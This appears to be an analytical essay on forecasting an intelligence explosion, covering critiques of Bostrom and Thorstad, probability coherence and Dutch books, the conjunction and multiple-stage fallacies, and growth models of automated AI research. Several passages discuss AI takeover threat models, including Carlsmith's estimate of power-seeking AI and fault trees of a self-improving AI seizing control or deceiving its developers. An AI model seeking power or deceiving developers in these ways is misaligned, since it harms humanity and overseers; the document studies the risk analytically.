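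The rise in effort does not establish that by itself. Each doubling of transistor counts came to require eighteen times as much effort, but recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence grew in step with transistor counts, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad is right only if intelligence grew far more slowly. For example, if each doubling of transistor counts added a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how one assigns numbers to intelligence, which nobody has settled.

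Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A system with human-level understanding and a computer's reading speed might master the Library of Congress within weeks, and its owners could buy more computers for it. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of this part of Bostrom's book, one reader asked why a human-level AI would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of text from the start, which supports this objection. Another comment was that more reading and more hardware are one-off gains, so the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

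### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth that the singularity hypothesis requires. One concerns the burden of proof. The other four are that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physics sets limits, and intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would also find progress getting harder, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who works on it.

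The usual reply is that growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find, if the research workforce grows fast enough. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency makes the next doubling take 50 percent more work, but also doubles the AI labour available to do it. The next doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If it needed three times as much work, it would take one and a half times as long. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on how steeply returns diminish, and Thorstad's examples don't establish that for AI. He acknowledges that some models used to argue for a singularity already include diminishing returns.

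Thorstad's partial answer is that these are often models of economic growth. He distinguishes the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he finds contentious but worth serious consideration. A model in which output or AI labour accelerates doesn't establish that any system would become as far superior to humans as humans are to mice.

On bottlenecks, he points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one-tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become only ten times faster. He first concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says it is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion", a much stronger claim. AI research at ten times its usual speed would still fit a decade's progress into one year. Ord's result about generation times also shows that a limit can slow growth without halting it. A minimum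 generation time rules out a singularity, but each generation may bring a larger percentage gain than the last, so growth can still be super-exponential.

Physical limits are less controversial. Thorstad mentions transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips that overheat and factories that cost billions of dollars. Chalmers and Ord also expect growth to stop somewhere, so the disagreement is about where it will stop. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum possible intelligence. Ord adds that a growth model that fails near some upper limit can still work well over a very large range below it. Neither argument establishes how high the limit is.

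Thorstad's last argument about growth is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The evidence from chess is weak, because the survey used Elo ratings, and a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad says nobody has proposed a plausible measure that grows exponentially. The odds of winning do, but he could fairly ask why they should be a better measure of intelligence than Elo ratings.

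Some critics also say that Thorstad treats fast and slow versions of the hypothesis as one. Bostrom's example takes 18 months, while Chalmers allows decades for each step. Opening mines and building chip factories takes time, which is a strong objection to a takeoff lasting weeks but a much weaker one to a takeoff lasting thirty years. Thorstad's critique is therefore stronger against Bostrom than against Chalmers. But the slower version also supports less alarming conclusions. Thorstad observes that it gives people more time to react and rival projects more time to compete, so it is harder to argue that one AI system would end up in control.

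### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, which is its probability before considering the evidence in question. In this sense, the principle follows from the rules of probability. Suppose two people agree that some evidence is a hundred times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. If one had a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10, the first should now give an explosion a probability of about 9 percent and the second about 92 percent.

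Thorstad sets the prior low because growth this fast and prolonged is so unusual, and because rapid growth tends to level off, as he expects world population to do. This is a reasonable starting point, but AI, unlike drugs and crops, may help with the research that improves it. Also, if the prior is low because growth usually runs into bottlenecks and harder problems, lowering the probability again for those obstacles would count them twice.

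The prior also depends on how much the hypothesis includes. Thorstad's version requires growth to keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude and to end with machines in control of humanity's future. Each added requirement makes the hypothesis less probable. The weaker claim that AI progress would become several times faster once AI did the research deserves a higher prior than the low one Thorstad assigns.

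A forecast of "no explosion" deserves some advantage because it covers so many futures, including one in which AI never reaches human level and one in which progress speeds up for a while and then stops. But it is not a neutral position, because particular versions of it make strong claims. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by a thousand, and someone predicts that progress will continue at today's pace. That person is predicting that each unit of labour will become a thousand times less productive. This could happen, perhaps because researchers would be waiting for computers to run their experiments, but it needs support just as a prediction of acceleration does.

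Splitting the probability evenly between the possible outcomes is no more neutral, because the result depends on how we divide them. If the options are "explosion" and "no explosion", each gets 50 percent. If we divide "no explosion" into steady progress and levelling off, an explosion gets 33 percent, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

Thorstad's conclusions also need to follow from his premises. He examines two leading philosophical defences of the singularity hypothesis and finds both inadequate. If he is right, those defences should barely move anyone from their prior, so people who started with a low probability should keep one. His advice not to place substantial confidence in the hypothesis follows for them. His remark that its falsity "should be uncontroversial" doesn't follow, because a hypothesis can be true even if leading defences of it are inadequate.

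Chalmers divides the burden more evenly, asking opponents to say which obstacle would prevent the explosion and proponents to argue that none exists. He also thinks that even a 1 percent chance of an explosion in the next century would make it a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. An unlikely forecast may therefore still be worth preparing for.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

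One way to find a hidden assumption is to look for a case in which every stated premise is true but the conclusion is false. The machines whose gains kept halving were such a case for Good's argument. We can then ask what extra premise would rule the case out, and whether there is reason to believe it. Armstrong and colleagues think it is legitimate to add assumptions the forecaster was unaware of making. The aim is to find where people actually disagree, and the method also works on sceptical arguments.

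Armstrong and colleagues apply this method to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that no machine could equal the human mind. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement that the system cannot prove. People can supposedly see that the statement is true, so Lucas concluded they are superior to any machine. Armstrong and colleagues find a hidden assumption in this argument, that a real computer program behaves more like an ideal reasoner who instantly proves everything provable than like a person. Neither people nor programs are ideal reasoners, so Lucas's defenders would have to argue for that assumption.

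Forecasts that extend a trend need a different check, because they may have no stated premises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law passes fairly well, though it may depend on a free market, which would be a hidden assumption. In Bostrom's example, Thorstad's figures suggest that the doublings would have slowed if research effort on chips had stayed at its 1971 level. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore assuming that effort, from people or AI, will keep growing.

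Stating a forecast's hidden assumption usually makes the forecast weaker but more likely to be true, because it no longer covers the futures in which the assumption fails. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. AI takes over AI research in five of them, and an intelligence explosion follows in three of those five. There is no explosion in the other five. The forecast "there will be an explosion" is true in three of the ten futures. The amended forecast, "if AI takes over AI research, there will be an explosion", is false only in the two futures where AI takes over research and no explosion follows, so it is true in eight.

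Amending the claim does not change the probability of an explosion, which is still 30 percent overall and 60 percent if AI takes over AI research. The forecaster therefore cannot use the amended claim's success rate of eight in ten to support the original claim. A critic who forces the amendment has not shown that an explosion is less likely than before, unless the forecaster had wrongly assumed the condition would be met.

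Conditions can also make a forecast uninformative. If the forecaster added "unless something prevents it", the forecast would be compatible with all ten futures. To avoid this, Chalmers restricted defeaters to things that stop a system from using a capacity it already has. Diminishing returns are not a defeater in this sense, so if they ended the process short of superintelligence, his argument would have failed.

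## Do the probabilities fit together?

Few forecasters are certain of every premise, so most attach probabilities to the steps of an argument or to its outcome. Anyone can check whether those numbers are compatible without knowing much about AI. Four rules do most of the work:

1. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100 percent. These two events are called complements.
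2. Two events together (a conjunction) are never more probable than either of them alone.
3. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other if the one happens. That last figure is a conditional probability.
4. If an event cannot happen without another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. The events are nested, one inside the other.

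Forecasts should be consistent across dates and definitions. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035, so the probability for 2035 must be at least as high as for 2030. A machine that outperforms people at every task also outperforms them at programming, so nobody should expect it sooner than a machine that outperforms them at programming. People easily break this rule when asked about each date or definition separately, as a large survey of AI researchers shows.

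The rules apply to one person's probabilities at one time. It isn't incoherent for Lifland and Mowshowitz to disagree about 2027, or for a forecaster to change a number after seeing new evidence. Two probabilities can also differ without contradiction if they assume different conditions. For AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, Lifland and colleagues gave a range whose middle is 50 percent, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If a reader accepts that 50 percent but sees a 20 percent chance of a slowdown, in which case such AI would have only a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2028, the reader's overall probability is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5, or 41 percent.

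### A forecaster who loses whatever happens

Imagine a forecaster who gives three numbers:

- 50 percent that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2030;
- 60 percent that superintelligence follows within two years if that happens;
- 20 percent that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2032.

Each number might seem reasonable on its own, but the last must be at least 30 percent. The chance that both steps happen is 60 percent of 50 percent, or 30 percent, and if both happen, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2032. The last number must be higher still if superintelligence could also arrive by then in some other way.

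Betting makes the mistake expensive. Someone who really holds these probabilities should think the following three bets fair:

- The forecaster pays $60 for a bet that returns $100 if superintelligence follows within two years of AI taking over research. If AI has not taken over research by the end of 2030, the $60 comes back.
- The forecaster pays $30 for a bet that returns $60 if AI takes over research by the end of 2030.
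- The forecaster accepts $20 and promises to pay out $100 if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2032.

| What happens | Two-year bet | Research bet | 2032 bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't take over research by 2030; no superintelligence by 2032 | $0 | −$30 | +$20 | −$10 |
| AI doesn't take over research by 2030; superintelligence by 2032 anyway | $0 | −$30 | −$80 | −$110 |
| AI takes over research; superintelligence within two years | +$40 | +$30 | −$80 | −$10 |
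| AI takes over research; superintelligence takes longer but arrives by 2032 | −$60 | +$30 | −$80 | −$110 |
| AI takes over research; no superintelligence by 2032 | −$60 | +$30 | +$20 | −$10 |

The forecaster loses at least $10 in every row, so the person on the other side of the bets can profit without any opinion about AI. A set of bets like this, each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but certain to lose money together, is called a Dutch book.

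The forecaster could fix this by raising the 20 percent to 30 or more, cutting the 60 to 40, or cutting the 50 to 33. The forecaster could also adjust all three, choosing the coherent probabilities closest to the original ones. Hess and Levine (2024) study this approach in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. If closeness means the smallest sum of squared changes, the three numbers become roughly 46, 57 and 26.5 percent. Other measures of closeness give slightly different answers. All of them ignore how the forecaster arrived at each number, though a 20 percent based on years of study should change less than a 60 percent made up on the spot.

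Small inconsistencies in a forecaster's probabilities matter little. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate a 48 percent chance on one run and 50 percent on the next. They measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, which is small when the discrepancy is small.

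Some people will reply that they never bet. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, have an answer that needs no bets, only a way of scoring forecasts once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives superintelligence 40 percent by 2030 but only 30 percent by 2035, and compare the total score with that of a person who says 35 percent for both dates:

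| Superintelligence arrives | 40 and 30 percent | 35 and 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| from 2031 to 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| later or never | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The incoherent forecaster does worse in every case. Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total score however things turn out. This holds for the Brier score and every other "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that rewards people for stating what they really believe. No coherent set scores worse than another set in every case.

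### Why a detailed story feels more probable

A scenario such as *AI 2027* contains dozens of events, and the whole story can't be more probable than any one of them, although added detail tends to make a story seem more likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35 percent chance.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85 percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

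Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They had another group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake on that scale. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

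Professional forecasters have also made the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together.

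Tversky and Kahneman think the longer story seems more likely because the invasion supplies a reason for the break. People find it easier to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable the cause and effect are together, and the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. In an experiment that supports this, 58 percent of students judged it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29 percent chose the longer description when it said that one man had had a heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, so that age no longer explained the heart attack.

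No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded people of a route to a crisis that the other group overlooked. That can be a good reason to raise an estimate, but the estimate for a crisis by any route has to rise as well. Readers who finish *AI 2027* believing its events are more likely than they had thought should therefore consider superintelligence by the story's date at least as likely as the story itself, and probably much more likely.

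In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests counting the details that one's favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The same check applies to sceptics' predictions. "AI progress will stall in 2028" is more probable than "AI progress will stall in 2028 because investors lose patience after a market crash", even if the second makes a better story. It can help to imagine a hundred futures and count those in which the prediction comes true, since people are much less likely to rate the more detailed prediction as more probable when they think in whole numbers of cases.

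### The multiple-stage fallacy

Someone who overapplies this lesson can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities together. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The main example in *multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. At 50 percent each, he would have had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 75 percent. A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages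 would still have only a 50 percent chance at the next.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecast of superintelligence has six steps, each with a 90 percent chance if AI progress is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. If easy and hard are equally likely, each step has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 percent. The correct answer is about 27 percent, because all six steps succeed 53 percent of the time if progress is easy and almost never if it is hard. The multiplication should use each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Once the first step has succeeded, progress is probably easy, so the second has an 82 percent chance and, if that succeeds too, the third has an 89 percent chance.

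Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the method "a doomed methodology" and concludes that people should not use it at all. The product is exactly right if each number really is conditional on the earlier steps, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. The difficulty is psychological, and the best-known estimate of AI risk shows how a careful forecaster deals with it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. He split the claim into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones above it were true:

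| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful skills such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
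| Some systems in use seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith worried that multiplying the probabilities of many premises could mislead for three reasons. It is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, people's reluctance to give very high probabilities makes the result fall with every added premise, and the conclusion might be true even if some premises were false. But he also argued that an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things it requires.

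As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The agreement is weak evidence, since he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. The two estimates are also slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the three-premise probability should be at least as high, but the unrounded products are 4.6 percent for three premises and 5.1 for six. Raising the 20 percent to 23 would remove the inconsistency, and he says that differences this small are noise.

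Other changes affect the result far more. If the first five probabilities were each ten points higher and the last were 100 percent, the result would be nearly 13 percent. His own low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Earlier arrival of powerful AI can't fully explain that rise, because even if the first premise were certain and everything else unchanged, the product would be only 7.9 percent. He must have raised his probability for a later premise or for catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

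He also had two doubts that weren't tied to any one premise. He suspected that detailed pictures of the future like this one are generally wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. By contrast, Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that figure much too low.

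### Adding up the routes

Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because it covers only one route to catastrophe. He lists others, such as someone building these systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or less capable systems seeking power. He would add a percentage point or two for them.

Engineers can include several routes to a failure by using a fault tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed fault trees to find the causes of system failures. An analyst puts the failure at the top and works backwards to its causes, joining them with two kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all the events below it, so the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities. An OR gate needs only one of them, so the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts any overlap. An event tree runs forwards instead, from a starting event through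 the possible sequences of events that follow.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew fault trees for catastrophes in which a self-improving AI seizes control from humanity. The trees use routes proposed by earlier writers and show where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum think such diagrams can guide action even before anyone has put numbers in them.

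A small probability tree would have helped the forecaster who lost the bets. Superintelligence can arrive by the end of 2032 in three mutually exclusive ways. In the first, AI takes over research by 2030 and superintelligence follows within two years, which the forecaster already puts at 30 percent. In the second, AI takes over research by 2030 and superintelligence takes longer than two years but still arrives in time, for which we might allow 2 percent. In the third, superintelligence arrives in time even though AI had not taken over research by 2030, for which we might allow, say, 5 percent. The total is 37 percent, compared with the forecaster's 20 percent.

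Adding the probabilities is safe here because no future falls under two of the headings. Categories often do overlap, and *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake to Silver's. Suppose a pessimist lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance. Adding them gives 100 percent. If the routes are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 65 percent. If they always happen together, for example because they all depend on an AI having learned to deceive its developers, it is 10 percent. A list of routes is therefore of little use for estimating the total risk without an estimate of how much they overlap.

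### Do coherent forecasters do better?

Someone who knows nothing about AI could follow all these rules, which raises the question of whether coherent forecasters are more accurate. Early studies found no consistent link. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that those studies were too small, and that they let errors in opposite directions cancel out when measuring coherence but not when measuring accuracy. Later research did find a link. For example, superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

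The link is useful when combining many people's estimates. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd and colleagues combined forecasts using a method that repairs their incoherence, which improved forecasts about sport and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applied the idea to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to people rated more credible by the method made the combined forecast more accurate than repair alone did.

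Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), asked for extra estimates to detect incoherence. A participant might judge the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Adjusting each person's answers to make them coherent, and giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent, improved on a simple average by up to 30 percent.

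Collins and colleagues give two explanations for such results. Sometimes following the rules of probability produces the right answer, as when the task is to combine statistics correctly. In other cases, coherence is only a sign of knowledge. Anyone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will, without trying to be coherent, say 100 percent for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 100 for one or the other. This second explanation doesn't apply well to superintelligence, because nobody knows the answer yet. Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on one task was of limited use in predicting accuracy on another.

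Paleka and colleagues ran a similar test on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with different prompts, using ten rules of consistency. The models answered questions with known outcomes, taken from forecasting websites or based on news articles, along with logically related questions. On the website questions, a forecaster's violations of the rule for conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score, so less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On the news questions the correlation was 0.71. Violations of the rule for complements predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke this rule in more than half of cases, counting only errors at least as bad as giving an event and its complement probabilities that add up to 110 percent.

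The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o mini more accurate by adjusting its answers to related questions so that they fitted together better. The model became more coherent on the rules they had targeted, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. This is compatible with the proof by Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score for a set of related answers. The improvement may be tiny, as in the example of 2030 and 2035, and individual answers may get worse. Paleka and colleagues think coherence and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both.

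Forecasts can also easily pass coherence tests without being accurate. A model that gives 50 percent for every question satisfies several of the ten rules. Collins and colleagues warn of "false experts" who are confidently wrong. Someone certain that Aldrin was the first person on the moon will give 0 percent for Armstrong, 100 percent for Aldrin and 100 percent for one or the other, and no bettor could build a Dutch book against them.

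Forecasts of superintelligence can also be coherent and wrong. One forecaster might give 80 percent to AI taking over research by 2030, 90 percent to superintelligence within two years if it does, and 75 percent to superintelligence by the end of 2032. Another might give 5, 10 and 1 percent. Both sets are coherent, because the third probability is at least the product of the first two, which is 72 percent for the first forecaster and 0.5 percent for the second. But at least one of them must be badly wrong about how AI research works.

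## When does a growth model imply an explosion?

Forecasters who disagree about what follows once AI takes over AI research often disagree about a few quantities, such as how much harder each new improvement is to find. A growth model puts those quantities into equations, so readers can work out which values lead to an explosion and which to a slowdown. One equation underlies most of these models:

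dA/dt = kA^p

A measures how good AI systems are. People disagree about what it should measure, so for now it stands for efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software does with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and the exponent p determines how much a higher A speeds up further progress.

| Exponent p | Effect of doubling A on the speed of progress | Growth of A |
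|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | linear |
| ½ | 1.4 times as fast | with the square of time |
| 1 | twice as fast | exponential |
| 2 | four times as fast | super-exponential, with a singularity |

If p is below 1, progress may speed up in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls. If p is exactly 1, the percentage rate is constant. If p is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising, and each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, like the halving generations in the earlier example. The time until the singularity is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the starting growth rate.

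### Where the exponent comes from

Economists usually derive p from a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for how researchers produce ideas. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

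With a fixed number of researchers, p equals 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. Yet technology has grown exponentially, which Jones explained by exponential growth in the population. If research labour grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate, where r is the returns ratio, λ/β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.5, so research labour that grows by 10 percent a year eventually makes A grow by 15 percent a year.

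Better software does not create more human researchers, but it does create more AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, their total labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by its efficiency, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the basic equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1. For example, if labour grows by 10 percent and r is 1.5, A tends towards growth of 15 percent. But labour now grows as fast as A, which pushes A towards still faster growth.

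Ord uses r for the exponent p, while Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use it for the returns ratio in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.25 and theirs is 1.5. The two are equal only at 1, so putting a number from one paper into an equation from another will usually give the wrong date.

Suppose that A starts out growing at 69 percent a year, compounded continuously, a rate at which it would double every year. Small changes in λ and β then lead to very different futures:

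| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Returns ratio r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| Thousandfold growth | 4.7 years | 10 years | 27 years |
| Millionfold growth | 5.6 years | 20 years | 177 years |
| Singularity | 5.8 years | none | none |

In the last column, the feedback loop still exists and AI still does all the research. But the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the AI workforce grows, and after 5.8 years the growth rate has fallen by half.

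The returns ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly, so a forecaster can't date the singularity from r alone. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but p would be only 1.1 and the singularity would be 14 years away.

The derivation also assumes that AI does every research task, that each unit of its labour fully substitutes for human labour, and that experiments never run short of computing power. People who disagree about whether an explosion is possible mostly dispute these assumptions and accept the algebra.

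### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord argues that the basic equation makes singularities look easier to reach than they are. All super-exponential growth in that equation leads to a singularity because the equation raises A to a fixed power. Suppose instead that each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A, and growth is super-exponential, but A is finite on every date. If A starts at 10 and the constant is 1, A is about 520 after one year and 24 million after two.

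An equation has a singularity only if A reaches infinity in a finite time, which we can check by adding up the time A needs for each small step. Ord considers cases like A log A a narrow zone, since a little duplicated effort could push growth out of it.

The basic equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement immediately sped up research. But a company has to develop, train and deploy a system before that system can help with its successor. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds of one unit each, and each round adds A² to A, the first values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is only 2 when the continuous equation reaches infinity.

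With rounds of a fixed length, no amount of improvement per round can produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Rounds have to get shorter. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

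A model that easily meets one condition but fails the other has no singularity. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time is infinite, so there is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 101 years, so there is a singularity, but A gains only about 14 in the first million rounds. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how alarming its forecast is.

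The theorem concerns generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If A grows by a larger factor each round while the rounds stay the same length, the doubling time falls towards zero but there is no singularity. Ord reaches the same conclusion without separate rounds, using a continuous equation in which the speed of progress depends on the value of A some time earlier.

Generation times probably can't fall to zero. Redesigning the software wrapped around a model may take seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Improving the training of a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through phases. Human researchers drive exponential growth at first. As AI takes over more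 of the work and generations get shorter, growth becomes super-exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually A levels off.

Suppose that every round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into ten years, producing a singularity. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop shortening after a little over nine years, when A is 17 million times its starting value. After that it doubles every month. Ord's correction therefore removes the infinity but would change little for the people living through the growth.

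The correction matters more for dates. In the case with the singularity at 5.8 years, A would double every two months once it had grown a thousandfold, and every 12 days once it had grown a millionfold. If new systems take months to train, improvements can't feed back into research that quickly, so the last year or so of the curve is unreliable.

### Linked research sectors

AI can help design better chips as well as improve AI software, and better chips run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's law to a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

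The reason is easiest to see with two sectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up progress in software by 0.8 percent and in chips by 0.3 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up progress in chips by 0.8 percent and in software by 0.3 percent. Progress has to speed up by at least 1 percent for each 1 percent improvement, or the percentage growth rate falls. Improvement in one sector alone isn't enough to do that. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same test works with many sectors. All the effects go into a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for their combined strength, is above 1.

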